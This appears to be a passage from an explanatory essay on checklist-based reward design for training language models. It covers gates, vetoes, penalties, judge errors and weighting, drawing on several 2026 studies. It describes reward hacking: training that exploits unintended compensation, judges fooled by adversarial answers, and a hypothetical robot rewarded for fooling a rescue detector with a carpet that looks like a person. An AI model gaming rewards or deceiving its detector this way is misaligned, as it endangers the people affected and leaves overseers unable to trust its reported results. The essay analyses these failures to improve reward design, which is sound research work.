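Grouping the checklist items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that adding up item scores caused part of the damage. Groups with partial credit and a single overall mark both did about as well as strict groups, so the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is best. None of the successful versions awards points for each item separately.

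Even the best of these models scored about 17 points below the original on appropriateness. Training a model to imitate example answers led to much better appropriateness and about the same coverage, but it lowered scores on two exam-style tests of medicine and science.

One reason for the remaining gap is that the groups themselves still add up. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 items have a total weight of 233, and the researchers' method puts them in four groups:

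| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that misses the emergency but passes the other three groups scores 174 out of 233, or 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. The generator gave twice as much weight to listing the possible causes correctly as to sending the person to hospital.

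### Gates, vetoes and penalties

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a gate to the whole answer. They train models to answer questions about images, and divide each checklist into essential and additional items. The reward is zero if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied, no matter how many additional items the answer satisfies. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum.

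Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for correct final answers. The gate may have contributed, but the checklists and the way of judging them also changed, and no experiment removed only the gate.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto. Its checklists include "pitfalls", which are common errors such as describing something that isn't in the image. If the judge confirms one, the response loses its credit for both the checklist and the final answer. Adding checklists to a reward for the final answer raised the average score from 66.25 to 67.74, and a more precise way of crediting parts of the response raised it to 68.04. These experiments did not test the veto separately.

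A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* multiplies the rewards for good behaviour by f × σ(f), where f is the correctness score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 0 when f is 0, about 0.31 when f is 0.5 and about 0.73 when f is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore gains nothing from being concise or well organised. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead records which items depend on others, and reduces the credit for an item when something it depends on is missing.

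Penalties are weaker when other scores can still make up for them. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that use software tools and scores them from −1 to 1 on safe tool use, safe tool inputs, safe replies and helpfulness. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable rule gets a penalty score on that dimension, but the four scores are then combined in a weighted average. For sensitive tasks, the weights are 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5.

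Suppose the penalty is −1. An agent that uses a forbidden tool but is otherwise perfect scores

(−2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.41

An agent that is perfectly safe but completely unhelpful also scores 0.41, because safe tool use and helpfulness have the same weight. The rule is non-negotiable only within its own dimension, so high scores on other dimensions can still offset a violation.

The method nevertheless lowered the average risk score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a tool-use test fell only from 83.7 to 79.5. In separate experiments, Loye and colleagues varied the weights and removed one dimension at a time. Removing the score for safe replies made the model 12 points less safe. They did not test the penalty for breaking a non-negotiable rule in either set of experiments.

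### What gates cost

A gate can remove the partial credit that a model needs to learn. The training algorithm in most of these studies compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from the reward when they all score the same. When the researchers put a whole medical checklist into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards. The gradual gate in *What Broke & Why* also gives little guidance on tasks so hard that almost every answer is wrong.

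Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails each satisfied item 5% of the time, independently. An answer that satisfies all ten items in a gated group then loses the group's entire credit about 40% of the time. If the items were summed instead, it would lose only 5% of the credit on average.

A judge can also open the gate by mistake. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained marked 95% of items correctly on ordinary answers, but its false-positive rate was 18% on answers designed to fool it. Where possible, they had the model only extract the answer and used a program to compare it with the correct one. Without the program, the false-positive rate was 21%. In one example, a judge without this check gave full credit to an answer that described a "main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler.

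### Equal weights with unequal influence

Judges can also change how much an item counts in a plain sum. Some score each item by how confident they are that the answer satisfies it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define an item's gain as its average score when satisfied minus its average score when not. The item's real influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain.

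Suppose a judge scores a clear emergency referral at 2 on average and a missing one at −2, but scores a reminder to drink water at 10 if it is there and −10 if it isn't. Including the referral raises its score by 4, and including the reminder raises its score by 20, so with equal weights the reminder counts five times as much as the referral.

Dividing each item's scores by its gain would seem to solve this, but it made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to calculate the gains. To explain this, they split the difference in reward between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

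average gain × (extra items satisfied) / (number of items) + effect of unequal gains + judge's noise

Dividing by the gains removes the second part but enlarges the noise on items with small gains. In the example, a 1-point error in the referral's score becomes 0.25, while the same error in the reminder's score becomes 0.05.

The alternative method finds the typical low and high scores for each set of answers and moves any score outside that range to the nearer of the two. This limits how much any one item can contribute, and it raised the share of correct rankings to 77.2%. A model trained with the adjusted scores reached 52.2 on a writing test, compared with 45.8 for one trained with the raw scores.

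But Fan and colleagues count an answer as better whenever it satisfies more items. Their method makes the count more accurate but doesn't address whether answers should be judged by counting. An answer that satisfies eight minor items would still score higher than one that satisfies only the item for an emergency referral.

### A gate in the burning building

The medical results are good evidence that training can exploit compensation the designer never intended, and that moderately larger weights may not prevent it. They are weaker evidence about trading a person's life against many objects, because the checklist studies did not test that tradeoff.

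An explanation of cholesterol is little use to someone who dies of a heart attack that evening, so it makes sense to withhold credit for it when the response omits emergency advice. But most stored objects keep their value for other people after someone dies, so a gate that withholds credit for saving objects when a person is lost needs a moral reason, such as the view that no number of vases makes up for a death.

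A gate might also fail to enforce that view if it relies on an imperfect judge. Suppose the robot earns 1,000 points for the person and 1 for each object, but gets nothing unless a detector reports that the person is safe. The detector always recognises a real rescue, but wrongly reports one with probability e when the robot has left the person to die. With n objects, saving the storeroom then has an expected score of e × (1,000 + n), which is higher than the 1,000 for a rescue whenever

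n > 1,000 × (1 − e) / e

If the detector is wrong 1% of the time, it takes more than 99,000 objects to outweigh the person. If it is wrong 18% of the time, 4,556 are enough. Training could lower this number further by rewarding behaviour that fools the detector, such as carrying out a rolled-up carpet that looks like a person.
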